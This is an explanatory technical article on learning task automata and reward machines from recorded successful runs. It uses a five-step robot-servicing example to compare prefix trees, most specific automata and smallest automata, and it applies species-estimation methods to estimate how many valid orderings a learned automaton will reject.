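# What an agent loses when its learned task automaton accepts only the orderings it has seen

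## Task automata learned from recorded runs

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the events of a run in order and classifies the sequence as doing the task or not. Researchers use these machines to specify multi-step tasks for artificial agents, including robots, reinforcement-learning agents in simulated worlds and, more recently, language-model agents that make a series of tool calls. An engineer can write the automaton by hand, or a learning algorithm can build it from recordings of successful runs, so the engineer doesn't have to spell out the rules of the task.

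Recordings rarely show every way of doing a task, so whoever builds the automaton has to decide how it treats unrecorded sequences. The most cautious choice is to accept only the recorded orderings of the steps and refuse all others, whether they would hurt someone or be fine.

### A job in five steps

For example, a robot servicing a machine cuts the power (P), opens the panel (O), fetches a new part (F), replaces the worn part (R) and logs the job (L). P must come before O, because opening the panel on a powered machine exposes live parts. O and F must both come before R, because the robot needs an open panel to reach the worn part and a new part to replace it with. L can happen at any point. These rules form a partial order, which requires some steps to come before others but leaves some pairs of steps free to occur in either order.

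Five steps, each done once, have 5! = 120 possible orderings. Of the four steps other than L, R must come last, because O and F must come before it and P must come before O. The other three have three possible arrangements with P before O (POF, PFO and FPO). L can then go in any of five positions, so 3 × 5 = 15 orderings are valid.

Swapping P and O turns every ordering that cuts the power before opening the panel into one that opens a live panel, and vice versa, so the robot would open a live panel in half of the 120 orderings, or 60. In the remaining 45, which are harmless, the robot would open the panel safely but try to replace the part too early, and the replacement would fail.

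### Labels and traces

An automaton for this job receives labels, which are named high-level events such as "power cut", rather than camera images or joint angles. A labelling function, usually hand-written code, produces the labels. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines this function as taking the state of the environment, the agent's action and the resulting state, and returning the set of labels that hold at that moment. A trace is the sequence of those sets over one run. In the servicing job, at most one event happens at a time and most moments have no label, so a trace can be written as a string such as PFORL.

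Some shortening of this kind is common. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) optionally deletes consecutive repeats of the same observation before learning. This saves a good deal of computation, but it also removes information about durations. If the robot had to wait a minute after P for a capacitor to discharge, a compressed trace would not show whether it had waited.

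For language-model agents, the events are mostly tool calls. *AgentLTL* (2026) defines a trace as a finite sequence of calls, each with a tool name, its arguments, its result and its position. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) keep much less detail. They map every message in a run to one symbol from an alphabet of between 6 and 42 symbols across their twelve datasets. Before learning starts, somebody has to decide whether "delete file" is one label or a different label for each file, and that decision determines which orderings count as the same.

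The automaton cannot detect an event that has no label. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, point out that if a task gives a reward for reaching a particular place, the labelling function must emit an event for that place, or no machine that reads labels can give the reward correctly. A missing label can also hide a danger. Suppose the engineer labels O, F, R and L but forgets P. A run that cuts the power first and a run that opens the live panel first then both leave the trace OFRL, and no automaton can tell them apart, however cautiously it was built. Labels can also be wrong. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, model each label as the reading of a sensor that sometimes misses an event and sometimes reports one that did not happen.

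### From automaton to reward

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of labels, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives at most one next state for each combination of state and label. It begins in the start state and makes one transition for each label in the trace. It accepts the trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends, and rejects it if it is in any other state or reaches a label for which it has no transition from its current state. The set of traces it accepts is its language.

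One automaton for the servicing job has a state for every set of finished steps that the constraints allow. There are seven such sets for P, O, F and R, from none finished to all four finished, and each can occur with or without L, which makes 14 states. This automaton accepts all 15 valid orderings and nothing else. Someone who knows the constraints can write it down in a few minutes.

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward in future. Standard algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but tasks with several steps break that assumption. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. If its state doesn't record earlier requests,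 the robot may learn to make coffee always or never.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the reward machine for such tasks, a task automaton whose transitions give reward. In its simple form it has a finite set of states, a start state, a function δ that gives the next machine state for each machine state and set of labels, and a second function that gives the reward for each transition. For the servicing job, the transition that completes the job could give a reward of 1 and every other transition a reward of 0.

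The agent then learns over pairs (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u the state of the machine. When the robot stands before the closed panel, s may look the same whether or not it has already thrown the breaker in the next room. But u differs, because the label P has moved the machine on, and over pairs the reward once more depends only on the present. A single learning step runs as follows. In the pair (s, u) the agent takes action a, and the environment moves to s′. The labelling function reports the labels, the machine moves to u′ = δ(u, labels), and it pays r. The algorithm then shifts its estimate of the value of taking a in (s, u) towards

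r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′),

where q is the current estimate, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Since the algorithm has the machine at hand, it can also work out what the same move would have paid in every other machine state, and the 2018 algorithm updates all of those estimates together.

In small environments, where the agent can keep a separate estimate for each pair and action, this procedure provably converges to an optimal policy. But as Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) stress in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, the policy is optimal with respect to the machine, which may exclude some valid ways of completing the task. If the machine requires event a before event b, and in some situation b before a would be quicker, the agent learns the slower order even though the convergence guarantee holds.

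One of the hand-written machines from 2018 rewards an agent for bringing both coffee and mail to an office. From its start state, one branch goes through coffee first and another through mail first, and the two meet again before the office. The designers drew both branches because they knew the order did not matter. A learner that had seen only coffee-first runs would have had no record of the mail-first branch.

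Reward machines and plain automata are similar enough that results about one usually apply to the other. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that every reward machine has an equivalent deterministic automaton with one extra state. That automaton reads labels together with rewards, and accepts a sequence exactly when the reward machine would output those rewards for those labels.

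### The prefix tree

The prefix tree is the most literal automaton one can build from recordings. It has one state for each distinct prefix of a recorded trace, including the empty prefix, which is the start state, or root. Reading a label moves the automaton from the state for one prefix to the state for that prefix with the label added. The accepting states are those for complete recorded traces.

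Suppose an operator has recorded three successful services: POFRL, PFORL and POFLR. The algorithm starts with only a root state and reads the first trace label by label. No branches exist yet, so it adds a state for each label: P, PO, POF, POFR and POFRL. For the second trace, it follows the existing branch to P. The next label is F, but the only branch from P is for O, so the algorithm starts a new branch with the states PF, PFO, PFOR and PFORL. The third trace matches the first up to POF, so the algorithm adds only POFL and POFLR.

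| Trace added | Beginning already in the tree | New states | States in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (root only) | – | 1 | 1 |
| POFRL | empty | 5 | 6 |
| PFORL | P | 4 | 10 |
| POFLR | POF | 2 | 12 |

The finished tree has 12 states and accepts three orderings. It rejects the other 117, of which 60 would open a live panel, 45 would fail because access or a part is missing, and 12 would service the machine successfully. The tree does not distinguish between these groups because a collection of successful runs contains no examples of failure, so the learner cannot separate dangerous orderings from safe ones that have not yet been recorded.

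Published learners often build this tree, but mostly to store traces. If the operator had recorded all 15 valid orderings, the tree would have had 53 states, against 14 for the automaton that tracks finished steps. An agent that treats POFR and PFOR as separate states has to learn the same last step twice. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2021) use the tree to learn reward machines because two traces with the same beginning must reach the same machine state after it, and the tree stores that beginning once. Their method then assigns each tree node to one of a limited number of machine states, choosing the assignment that best narrows down which observations can come next. The agent acts on the resulting small machine rather than on the tree.

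A second family of learners shrinks the tree by merging pairs of states that behave alike. *Learning state machines via efficient hashing of future traces* (2022) describes the starting tree as an exact representation of the recorded traces. Gaon and Brafman use a small example to show how merging lets the machine accept sequences that were not recorded. If an accepting root merges with the state that label *a* leads to, the transition between them becomes a loop, and the machine accepts any number of *a*'s in a row.

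Cho and colleagues merge more aggressively, fusing all states that the same label leads into. They note that the unmerged tree accepts only the beginnings it has observed, while the merged machine can replay new runs. On the datasets they tested, the merged machine still rejected at least 99.9% of real traces whose events they had shuffled. In the servicing job, merging the 12-state tree by last label yields six states. The resulting machine accepts PORL, a job in which the robot never fetched the part, but none of the 12 missing valid orderings. Three traces are far too few for this method, and Cho and colleagues also prune rare transitions, so the example is little guide to its performance on real logs. It does show that merging can admit an invalid run without admitting any new valid ones. Learners differ in how much they merge, with several options between the raw tree and the smallest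 machine that fits the recordings.

Of the work on learned task automata, *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) is closest to the case of an operator who has only a few good runs. Its system takes 2 to 10 passing runs of a software agent, turns each into a prefix tree, merges the trees, and keeps only the states that every successful path must pass through. A new run passes if it visits those states in order, whatever else it does in between. Sharma and colleagues reject exact sequence matching because it would fail a correct run over a loading screen that appears in one run and not in the next. With three training runs, their system classified all 25 test runs correctly, though every run came from one synthetic bug scenario.

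### Reward, filter or plan

The effect of a refusal on the agent depends on where the designers put the automaton. The 12-state tree is missing both FPORL, a valid ordering in which the robot fetches the part before anything else, and OPFRL, in which the robot opens a live panel.

An automaton used as a reward machine discourages the orderings it rejects but does not prevent them, so the robot can still carry out either FPORL or OPFRL. FPORL services the machine but earns no reward, so the robot learns to avoid it. OPFRL also earns no reward, but the robot opens a live panel before it learns this, and may do so many times while exploring.

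A filter between the agent and the environment blocks refused actions before they happen. In reinforcement learning such a filter is called a shield, after *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which also identifies the main difficulty, that somebody has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn that model from the agent's own experience, again by merging the states of a prefix tree. They let the agent take actions it has never tried, since blocking them would also stop the exploration it needs. A raw prefix tree used as a filter blocks untried actions by default. It stops both FPORL and OPFRL at the first step because every recorded run begins with P, so the robot never touches the live panel but also never fetches the part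 early.

In the third use, the automaton is a plan, and a controller picks the agent's next step from the transitions that leave the current state. Varricchione and colleagues describe an earlier system by Illanes and colleagues that combines this use with reward. The system plans the task, converts the plan into a reward machine, and uses that machine to train a controller that chooses the next high-level step. In the experiments of Illanes and colleagues, machines built from partial-order plans, which allow any step whose predecessors are finished, did better than machines built from sequential plans, which fix a single ordering. With the 12-state tree as the plan, the controller can choose only P at the root, so it never tries FPORL.

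How the automaton is used also affects what can be learned when it rejects a valid ordering. If it supplies the reward, a successful run that earned nothing still leaves a complete trace, which a learner can add to its training data if something other than the automaton reports that the task was completed. The method of Parać and colleagues works this way, learning a new machine whenever the agent produces a trace that the current one appears not to accept. If the automaton filters actions, the record shows only a blocked first step, not how the run would have ended. If it serves as the plan, the robot never attempts the 12 valid orderings, so they stay out of the recordings for as long as the robot alone produces them.

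## Degrees of caution: recorded runs only, the smallest language, the smallest machine

Many automata accept the three recorded services, POFRL, PFORL and POFLR. One is the prefix tree, which has 12 states. Another has a single accepting state that loops back to itself on every label. A learner therefore needs a rule for choosing among them, and the rules in use produce very different machines.

The most literal rule is to keep the prefix tree, which accepts only the recorded traces. Another is to choose the most specific automaton in a permitted class, such as all automata with at most n states. An automaton is most specific if it accepts every recorded trace and no other automaton in the class does so with a language that is a strict subset of its own. A third is to choose the smallest consistent automaton, which has the fewest states among all those that accept the recorded successes and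 reject any recorded failures.

A learner can reach all of these machines by merging states of the prefix tree. Every grouping of the tree's states gives an automaton, and merging groups never removes a sequence the automaton already accepts. Dupont, Miclet and Vidal (1994), in *What is the search space of Regular Inference?*, therefore treat learning as a search through a lattice, with the tree at one end and the one-state machine at the other. Even the servicing tree's 12 states can be grouped in 4,213,597 ways.

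### Two runs and four automata

Suppose a robot moves boxes, with the label *a* for picking one up and *b* for putting one down. The operator has recorded one run with one box and one with two, so the sample is {ab, abab}. The state counts below leave out the rejecting sink, an extra state that a complete automaton enters when no other transition applies.

| States | Language | Shortest unrecorded run accepted |
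|---|---|---|
| 5 | ab and abab only | none |
| 3 | ab repeated one or more times | ababab |
| 2 | ab repeated any number of times, including zero | the empty run |
| 1 | every sequence of a and b | the empty run |

The five-state automaton is the prefix tree, with states for the empty run, a, ab, aba and abab. No smaller automaton has the same language. An automaton reading abab passes through five positions, so with four states or fewer it must visit some state twice. The path between the two visits is a loop, and an automaton that accepts abab also accepts it with that loop repeated any number of times. With one fewer state, a learner that still accepts abab therefore accepts infinitely many runs instead of two.

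Merging a with aba, and ab with abab, gives the three-state automaton. It accepts runs that move one or more boxes, which is probably what the operator meant. If the learner also merges the start state with ab, two states remain and the start state becomes accepting, so a robot that does nothing counts as having finished. The one-state automaton also accepts b alone, in which the robot puts down a box it never picked up.

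Each of these automata is most specific when the limit on states equals its own number of states. With a limit of four, the three-state automaton is still most specific, because no four-state automaton accepts both recordings and only part of what the three-state one accepts. A new four-state automaton is also most specific. It accepts ab, and aba followed by zero or more b's, so a robot still holding the second box counts as having finished.

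A limit of three states also leaves more than one most specific automaton. Another three-state automaton loops on a in its start state and moves on b to an accepting state. From there, a leads to a second accepting state, which loops on b. This automaton accepts both recordings and rejects ababab, but it also accepts b alone. Neither its language nor "one or more repetitions of ab" contains the other, so neither is more specific. Either this automaton or one that accepts only part of its language must therefore also be most specific. A recording of ababab would rule out either one.

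### What a size limit does to the servicing job

If size is not limited, the most specific automaton for a finite sample accepts exactly that sample, because any automaton that accepts all the recordings must accept at least those. It can have fewer states than the prefix tree. In the servicing job, POFR and PFOR can each be completed only by L, so they can share a state, and the three final states can be merged into one. These merges reduce the tree from 12 states to nine without changing its language.

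No automaton with at most eight states accepts only the sample, so the learner has to generalise. One most specific automaton with eight states reaches the same state after POF and PFO. It accepts a single new ordering, PFOLR, which happens to be valid. With a limit of seven, one most specific automaton also merges the states after PO and PF. It then can't distinguish a robot that has opened the panel from one that has fetched the part, so it accepts PFFRL, in which the robot fetches two parts and never opens the panel. It also accepts three other sequences that cannot succeed. This second merge added only invalid sequences, although the learner applied the same criterion as before.

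Knowing the right number of states doesn't solve this. The automaton for all 15 valid orderings has 14 states, but an operator who set the limit at 14 would still get an automaton that accepts only the three recorded orderings, because nine states are enough for those. The limit has an effect only when accepting exactly the recorded orderings would take more states than it allows. If the operator recorded 14 of the 15 orderings, leaving out only PFORL, an exact automaton would need 16 states. A limit of 14 would then force the learner to accept at least one unrecorded sequence, and the correct automaton would be the most specific one within the limit.

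The class can also be defined without reference to states. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) also learn temporal logic formulas, limiting the number of distinct subformulas. "No O until P" has only four, and it directly expresses the constraint that protects the robot from a live panel. Partial orders are another possible class. Different classes can give different most specific answers for the same recordings.

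### Finding a most specific automaton

Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed combining language inclusion with a state limit in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019). They were responding to E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that no learner can identify every finite automaton from successes alone, however many it receives. After any number of recordings of the box-moving robot, for example, the longest run so far might be the longest one allowed, or there might be no maximum. A state limit leaves only finitely many languages. If the correct one is among them, enough recordings will eliminate every language that leaves out a valid run, and the correct language is then the smallest one left.

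Given a set of successful traces and a limit n, Roy and colleagues look for an automaton that accepts every trace and has at most n states, counting the rejecting sink. No other automaton that meets both conditions may have a strictly smaller language. They use only successful traces because failures can be unrealistic to collect, as when a self-driving car would have to hit a pedestrian to produce one.

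Their algorithm starts with the one-state automaton that accepts everything and repeatedly shrinks its language. At each step it writes a formula in propositional logic that has a solution exactly when some automaton within the limit accepts all the traces and has a strictly smaller language. A SAT solver then searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula. If it finds a solution, that solution describes the next automaton. If none exists, the current automaton is most specific.

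To compare languages, the formula tracks the pairs of states that the current and new automata can reach on the same sequence. The new automaton must reject every sequence that the current one rejects. It must also reject at least one sequence of at most n² labels that the current one accepts.

Avellaneda and Petrenko's earlier method adds artificial failures to the sample one by one, and many of the automata it tries are no better than the one before. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, the new method took about a tenth as many steps but a similar running time. The new method starts with an automaton that accepts too much and narrows it, so an operator who stops early gets one that still accepts too much.

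The best known bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with n. In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, Bordais and Neider (2025) replace comparing languages with counting the sequences of up to 2n − 2 labels that an automaton accepts. They prove that an automaton with the lowest possible count is also most specific. This is because any two automata with at most n states and different languages disagree on some sequence of at most 2n − 2 labels, so an automaton with a strictly smaller language would also have a lower count.

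Counting accepted sequences can also separate two automata when neither one's language contains the other's. The two three-state automata for the box-moving robot each have four states when the sink is included, so the count covers sequences of up to six labels. The automaton for one or more repetitions of ab accepts three of these sequences, and the odd one accepts 21.

Bordais and Neider's main theorem is that this counting problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist. The problem is to decide whether some automaton with at most n states accepts all the recorded traces and at most k sequences of up to 2n − 2 labels. Bordais and Neider leave open whether finding a most specific automaton without counting is easier.

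A learner can find the lowest count by binary search. With m labels, this takes at most (2n − 1) · log₂ m calls to a SAT solver, or about 44 for the servicing job with nine states and a sink. That is far better than an exponential bound, but when Bordais and Neider implemented the counting approach with an integer-programming solver, it was much slower than Roy and colleagues' algorithm, which needed at most about 20 steps on the same samples.

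Counting was more useful for giving the older algorithm a starting point. Bordais and Neider used a quick random search to find an automaton with a low count, then started the older algorithm from there. This clearly reduced the total time in three of ten cases that had taken the older algorithm at least 500 seconds. All of these tests used three labels and at most eight states. The servicing job is larger than any of them, with five labels and a correct automaton of 14 states.

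### The smallest machine needs failures

When the recordings include only successes, the smallest consistent automaton is always the one-state machine that accepts everything, because no recording contradicts it. In the servicing job, it accepts all 120 orderings, including the 60 that open a live panel, and it also accepts a robot that does nothing.

Looking for a small machine makes more sense when the sample includes failures. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) gives the usual motivation, Occam's razor. The tree fits any sample but does not generalise, and a simpler automaton might. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits the sample is NP-hard.

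Suppose the operator also records OPFRL and marks it as a failure. The smallest machine that fits the records now has two states instead of one. One such machine moves to a rejecting state at P, returns to its accepting start state at O, and stays in its current state on every other label. Of the 120 orderings, it accepts exactly the 60 in which the robot cuts the power before opening the panel. These include all 15 valid ones, so the learner seems to have learned the most important rule from a single failure.

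But a different two-state machine fits the same four runs. It starts in state 1, and only state 2 accepts. P always leads to state 2, O always leads to state 1, and L switches between the two. This machine accepts LOPFR, in which the robot logs the job and then opens a live panel, and rejects LPOFR, which is valid. Both machines have the fewest states possible, so whether the robot is safe depends on which one the solver returns.

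Reward-machine learners usually collect more than successes. Parać and colleagues divide traces into goal traces, which must end in the machine's accepting state; dead-end traces, which must end in its rejecting state; and incomplete traces, which must end in neither. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) generates further incomplete traces by cutting goal and dead-end traces short.

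In the servicing job, this would exclude the one-state machine, because that machine accepts unfinished jobs such as POF. Three states would still be enough. A machine could advance one state at R and another at L, in either order, and ignore P, O and F until both had happened. It would accept OPFRL, which opens a live panel, because shortened versions of successful runs never include that mistake. The 2026 paper warns of a related gap, that an agent may collect goal traces along only one path and miss the dead-end and incomplete traces that a good machine needs. Part of its remedy is to add traces derived from an existing machine, which keeps what that machine covers but can't add dangers missing from it.

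The operator can also help by answering questions. Merrill describes Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, in which the learner asks whether particular sequences are valid and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the operator must provide a counterexample. L\* finds the smallest correct automaton with a number of questions that grows only polynomially, but it requires someone who can answer them.

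### The same extremes in process mining

Process mining studies business processes through the event logs of information systems. Its researchers also build models from recorded successes, and they have long compared the two extremes. The trace-listing model gives every recorded trace its own branch, so it has the same language as a prefix tree. The flower model allows any activity at any time, like the one-state machine. It is named for its usual drawing, which has a loop for each activity around a single centre.

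These models are often Petri nets, in which places hold tokens and an activity can occur only when every place leading into it holds a token. *Simplifying Discovered Process Models in a Controlled Manner* (Fahland and van der Aalst, 2012) points out that a net with no places can reproduce any log, and that each added place constrains what the net allows. Their method starts cautiously, with a model that allows only the behaviour in the log, and then folds parts of it together. The user can influence how much it generalises.

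van der Aalst, in *Process Mining*, objects to exact models on the ground that they only represent the log in another form and add no knowledge. The same talk notes that one model can be too strict in some parts and too loose in others. The seven-state servicing automaton is an example, since it accepts PFFRL but refuses the valid ordering FPORL.

Process miners judge a model by four criteria, which van Dongen, Carmona and Chatain (2016) define in *A Unified Approach for Measuring Precision and Generalization Based on Anti-alignments*. Fitness is how much of the recorded behaviour the model allows. Precision is how little unrecorded behaviour it allows. Generalisation is how well the model covers valid behaviour missing from the log, and simplicity is how uncomplicated the model is.

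To measure precision, they remove one trace from the log and look for the run of the model that differs most from the remaining traces. If the model allows only the recorded traces, that run is the removed trace itself, and precision is perfect. A second part of the score does the same kind of search with much longer runs. They tried this on a log with five distinct traces and obtained these scores, where 1 is best:

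| Model | Fitness | Precision | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-listing model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Flower model | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Model that generated the log | 1.000 | 0.871 | 0.206 |

Both extremes fit the log perfectly, so their fitness scores are the same. The model that generated the log has neither the best precision nor the best generalisation, and its generalisation score is far below the flower model's. A learner that maximised either score alone would therefore produce one of the extremes.

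For the servicing job, where the constraints are known, it is possible to count what each automaton accepts among the 120 orderings:

| Automaton | States | Recorded (3) | Valid but unrecorded (12) | Fails without danger (45) | Opens a live panel (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most specific, limit of eight | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Written from the constraints | 14 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
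| First two-state machine, using one failure | 2 | 3 | 12 | 45 | 0 |
| One state | 1 | 3 | 12 | 45 | 60 |

Precision does not distinguish between the last three columns, because all of them contain unrecorded orderings. The automaton written from the constraints therefore loses as much precision for accepting 12 orderings that would service the machine safely as it would for accepting 12 that opened a live panel. The prefix tree achieves perfect precision by rejecting all 12 valid orderings that nobody had recorded.

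## Coverage: how many recorded runs before the next valid one is accepted

The prefix tree built from POFRL, PFORL and POFLR rejects the other 12 valid servicing orderings until someone records them. How often this matters depends on the tree's coverage, the probability that the next valid run follows an ordering it accepts. The missing mass is one minus the coverage, which is the total probability of the valid orderings nobody has recorded yet. Each new recording tends to reduce the missing mass by less than the one before.

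### Equally likely orderings

Suppose a task has N valid orderings, all equally likely, and that the runs are independent, so the ordering of one run has no effect on the next. A run follows a particular ordering with probability 1/N and some other ordering with probability 1 − 1/N. The probability that all m recorded runs miss that ordering is therefore (1 − 1/N)^m. This holds for every ordering, including the one that the next run will follow, so

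expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^m.

For the servicing job, N is 15. Five recorded runs give an expected coverage of about 29%, 10 runs give 50%, 20 give 75%, and 44 give 95%. Coverage grows more slowly over time because later runs mostly repeat orderings that the tree already has. When only one ordering is missing, each run has a 1 in 15 chance of following it, so recording it takes 15 more runs on average. Recording all 15 orderings takes about 50 runs on average.

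For larger N, 95% coverage takes very close to 3N runs. A job with eight steps that can occur in any order has 8! = 40,320 valid orderings, so 95% coverage takes about 120,800 runs. At one run an hour, day and night, collecting them would take nearly 14 years. After 1,000 runs, the tree would still reject more than 97% of valid runs.

Steps with no constraints are the main reason for this growth. If the servicing robot also had to wipe down the housing, and could do so at any point, the job would have 15 × 6 = 90 valid orderings and would need about 270 runs for 95% coverage. A seventh step of the same kind would raise this to 630 orderings and about 1,900 runs. Someone writing the constraints by hand would add none for either step, since both can happen at any time. Learners that infer constraints instead of listing orderings can need far fewer runs.

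### Common orderings and the long tail

Valid orderings are rarely equally likely, because people and robots have habits. If ordering i has probability pᵢ, it is still missing after m runs with probability (1 − pᵢ)^m, and while it is missing it adds pᵢ to the missing mass. Adding these contributions over all orderings gives

expected coverage = 1 − Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^m.

Suppose half of all services follow POFRL, 20% follow PFORL and 10% follow POFLR. The other 12 orderings share the remaining 20% equally, so each has a probability of 1 in 60.

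| Recorded runs | Expected coverage, equally likely orderings | Expected coverage, with habits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 68% |
| 10 | 50% | 77% |
| 20 | 75% | 84% |
| 44 | 95% | 90% |
| 83 | 99.7% | 95% |

Habits speed up coverage at first, because a few runs are enough to record the common orderings. Coverage then grows more slowly than it would if all orderings were equally likely, because the remaining ones seldom occur. After 44 runs, each of the 12 rare orderings still has a 48% chance of being absent from the tree. On average, the tree would then contain about nine of the 15 orderings, despite its 90% coverage.

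Even when coverage is high, the rejected runs can also be concentrated in one situation. Suppose the robot needs to fetch the part first only on evenings when the storeroom is about to close. FPORL is then rare over the year, but on those evenings it may be the only ordering that works, and a tree without it would reject the job every time.

### Estimating what is missing

The operator usually doesn't know how many valid orderings there are or how likely each one is. Ecologists have a similar problem when they use a sample of animals to estimate how many species live in a forest, including species they haven't seen. Their methods work for recorded runs if the operator treats each ordering as a species and each run as one animal.

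Suppose the operator records 20 services under the habits described above:

| Ordering | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| POFRL | 10 |
| PFORL | 4 |
| POFLR | 2 |
| PFOLR | 1 |
| LPOFR | 1 |
| FPORL | 1 |
| PLOFR | 1 |

The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses only the orderings that occur once. If f₁ is the number of such orderings and n the number of runs,

estimated missing mass = f₁ / n.

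If we remove one run and build the tree from the rest, the tree rejects the removed run only if its ordering occurs nowhere else, which is true of f₁ of the n runs. If the runs are independent, the removed run tests the tree as well as a new one would, so f₁/n estimates how often the tree will reject the next valid run. Here the estimate is 4/20, or 20%. The true figure is 13%, because eight orderings, each with probability 1/60, are still missing from the tree.

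The Chao1 estimate is for the total number of orderings. It also uses f₂, the number of orderings recorded exactly twice. If S is the number of different orderings recorded so far,

estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂).

If f₂ is zero, the added term becomes f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. The idea is that when many orderings have occurred once and few twice, the recordings have only begun to reach the rare ones, and many more are probably missing. In the table, S is 7, f₁ is 4 and f₂ is 1, so the estimate is 7 + 16/2 = 15, which happens to be the true total.

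One more run can change that. If the 21st run repeats FPORL, f₁ falls to 3 and f₂ rises to 2, so the estimated total drops from 15 to 9.25. The estimated missing mass changes much less, from 20% to 14%. Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, describe Chao1 as a lower bound on the total, which is unbiased only if all the unseen species are equally likely. They also use a refined coverage estimate,

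1 − (f₁/n) · (1 − 2f₂ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)).

After 21 runs, this puts the missing mass at 13.4% instead of 14.3%.

*SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness, the share of all species (here, orderings) that the sample contains, from coverage, the share of probability that those species account for. After 21 runs, the operator has recorded seven of the 15 orderings, a completeness of 47%, but those seven account for 87% of valid runs. The operator can predict how often the tree will refuse a valid run from coverage rather than completeness.

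Both estimates are unreliable for very small samples. With the original three recordings, all different, Good-Turing puts the missing mass at 100% and Chao1 estimates a total of six orderings. If the operator had recorded POFRL three times instead, no ordering would have occurred exactly once, so the estimated missing mass would be zero and the estimated total one, although 14 valid orderings would be unrecorded. Imenkamp and colleagues warn that a small sample with no singletons can look complete, and recommend enlarging it.

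They also warn that a recording error, such as a trace from a faulty sensor that will never occur again, raises f₁ and makes the sample look less complete than it is. Loops may leave no finite total for Chao1 to estimate, because the box-moving robot may have no limit on how many boxes it can move.

*Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2021) contains an invented log that has both problems. The log has 66 traces of six distinct kinds, and only one kind occurs once. Good-Turing therefore gives a missing mass of 1.5%, and Chao1 gives a total of six kinds, which would mean that none are missing. But Polyvyanyy and colleagues suppose that the log comes from a process with a loop, which can produce infinitely many different traces. The trace that occurs once is an error that this process cannot produce.

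### Evidence from event logs

Process-mining researchers have adopted these methods because they also have a sample of runs and no list of all possible runs. *Estimating Global Completeness of Event Logs* treats log completeness as a special case of species estimation. Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024), in *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery (Extended Abstract)*, argue that whether a log is representative depends on the analyst's question. The SpeciAL4PM software therefore lets the user choose what to count as a species, such as single activities, pairs of consecutive activities or whole traces. It can also estimate how many more traces the user needs to reach a chosen level of completeness.

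The choice of species can change the coverage estimate a great deal. Imenkamp and colleagues give an example with nine events in the order A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. Counting single activities, they estimate a coverage of 82%. The same sequence contains eight pairs of neighbouring activities, of which only AC occurs twice, and applying their formula to these pairs gives 28%. A prefix tree accepts a run only if its whole trace matches, so an estimate based on activities or pairs can greatly overstate the tree's coverage.

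van der Werf, Polyvyanyy and colleagues (2020), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, report how many whole traces are distinct in two public logs. One covers the handling of road traffic fines, the other the treatment of hospital patients with sepsis. They count 1,049 sepsis cases, while Kabierski and colleagues plot the same log with 1,050. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

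| | Road traffic fines | Sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 150,370 | 1,049 |
| Distinct traces | 231 | 845 |
| Distinct traces as a share of all traces | 0.15% | 81% |
| Types of event | 11 | 16 |
| Average events per trace | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Share of the other half that a tree built on a random half would refuse | under 0.2% | 77–81% |

The counts don't show how often each distinct trace occurs, but they limit how many traces a prefix tree would reject on average. Suppose a coin toss assigns each recorded trace to one of two halves, and the tree is built from the first half and tested on the second. A trace that occurs once has a 1 in 2 chance of landing in the test half, where the tree rejects it, so it causes half a rejection on average. If a trace occurs twice, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both copies land in the test half and are rejected, so the average is again half a rejection.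 Traces that occur more often cause fewer rejections on average.

The 845 distinct sepsis traces can therefore cause at most about 422 refusals on average among roughly 524 test traces, or 81%. The tree would refuse the fewest test traces, 77%, if every repeated trace appeared about five times. For the fines log, the same reasoning gives at most 116 refusals among about 75,000 test traces.

Even a tree built from every patient in the sepsis log would probably refuse most new patients, which would give an operator a reason to loosen the specification. At least 641 of the log's distinct traces must occur exactly once, because otherwise the log would contain more than 1,049 traces. At most 844 can occur once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore between 61% and 80%. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of distinct traces is at least about 1,850, more than twice the number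 in the log.

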